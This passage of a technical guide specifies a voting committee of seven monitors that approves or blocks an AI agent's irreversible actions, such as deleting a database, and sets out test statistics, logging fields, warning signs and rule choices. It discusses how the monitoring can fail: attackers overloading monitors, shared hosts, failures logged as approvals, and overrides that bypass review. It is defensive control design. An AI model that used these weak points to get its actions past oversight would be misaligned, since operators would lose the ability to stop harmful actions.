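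Only harmful actions count towards n. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a tester would have to sample about three million actions from live use to collect 3,000 harmful ones. The tester therefore has to build a test set with extra harmful actions and weight the results by how common harm is in live use.

The trials must also be independent. He and Yu ran 120 scenarios with unsafe changes five times each, and those 600 trials give less information than 600 different scenarios would. Rewording 30 attacks 100 times each does not produce 3,000 independent tests. Zanolini adds that a test with zero failures bounds the failure rate only for the attacks it included.

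A clean record in live use is even weaker evidence, because a harmful action enters the record only if somebody notices it. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10% reply and report none. An operator who has seen no incidents should therefore check how many completed actions anyone has examined.

The final figures should come from actions that nobody used to choose the threshold or revise the prompts. Jarmak recommends setting aside a group of these actions before tuning begins and recording each time someone opens it.

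### What to log and watch

Besides each monitor's raw reply, time of arrival and status, the log for each decision should contain:

- the exact command, the type of action and the evidence each monitor received
- the rule's version, the denominator, the deadline and the decision
- whether the missing votes were pivotal
- any override, with the names of the people, their reason and the expiry time

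The log should also record the version of each monitor's model and prompt, and the company that actually ran the model. Zanolini sent calls to one model through a routing service, which spread 1,020 of them over at least five hosts. Two monitors that use different services may therefore share a host without the designer knowing.

Jarmak separates whether a checker ran reliably on the right material from whether its judgement was good. Silence rates measure only the first, so the operator should keep submitting labelled test actions to test its judgement.

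| Sign of trouble | What to check |
|---|---|
| Silence rises for one type of action | Whether those actions now need longer checks, or an attacker is overloading the monitors |
| Pivotal silence rises but total silence does not | Whether votes are going missing in closer decisions |
| The denominator falls below seven | Whether a health check is removing monitors from the list |
| Several monitors go silent together | Whether they share a host, network or credential |
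| A monitor starts approving nearly everything | Whether a person has stopped reading, or software is recording failures as approvals |
| Overrides become common | Whether false blocks are pushing people to bypass the committee |
| The gateway stops blocking anything | Whether a known dangerous test command still fails |

The operator should compare silence rates within each type of action, since an overall average can hide a change in a rare type. Suppose a monitor usually misses 2% of its votes on deletions and then misses 12 out of 200. At its usual rate, the expected number is 4, and the probability of missing at least 12 by chance alone is below 0.1%.

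### A complete specification for the seven monitors

This specification covers actions that are impossible to undo. For other actions, the designer can start from the earlier table of defaults.

| Item | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any action that the gateway's own records do not show to be reversible | The agent may be wrong about what it can undo |
| Members | Five language models, one rule-based checker and one person | They have different weaknesses |
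| Shared causes | No source, provider or host serves more than three monitors | One bad source cannot supply four approvals, and one outage leaves four monitors able to approve |
| Motion | "Run this exact command" | If the motion fails, nothing irreversible happens |
| Denominator | The seven monitors on the list when voting opens | An outage cannot lower the requirement |
| Approvals | Four | This is the only number that tolerates both three wrong approvals and three lost ones |
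| Ballots | Approve, block, or "cannot assess" with a reason | A forced guess would look like a judgement |
| Missing votes | None counts as an approval | Silencing monitors cannot get an action approved |
| Evidence reports | If two monitors name missing or conflicting evidence, with any ballot, an approved action goes to review | A monitor gains nothing by abstaining instead of voting to block |
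| Deadline | Long enough for nearly all answers on harmful test actions | Those actions may take longest to investigate |
| Early decision | Only when no outstanding answer could change the result | Waiting would gain nothing |
| Retries | One, before the deadline, after a network or server error | The gateway must not ask again after a verdict |
| Open decisions | Also go to review if non-responses, or abstentions that name an unfinished check, could bring approvals to four | People handle only the cases that missing votes leave open |
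| Review | Two people outside the committee must approve, and without both approvals the action stays blocked | One person's mistake cannot run the action |
| Overrides | One authorised person can stop an action, while running a blocked one takes two who are not waiting for it | Stopping usually does less harm |
| Expiry | An approval covers one command for a short, fixed time | The facts may change |
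| Repairs | People, not the committee, approve repairs to the monitors' own servers | A failed committee could otherwise block its own recovery |
| Retesting | After any change of model, prompt, host or source, and at regular intervals | Old error rates may no longer apply |

The voting rule passes the three checks if every monitor ranks review between running and blocking. In the earlier example with 10% silence, two independent reviewers with the volunteers' error rate would bring unsafe approvals to 2.8%, compared with 4.2% for one.

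A designer is most likely to change the number of approvals required. For an action as serious as deleting a database, the earlier cost calculation favoured requiring five or six approvals, but requiring six would block a harmless action that lost more than one. If tests show that harmless actions rarely lose more than two approvals, the designer could require five.

In the database case, either of the two missing votes could be the fourth approval, so the command goes to two reviewers. If either reviewer refuses or does not reply, the database is kept.
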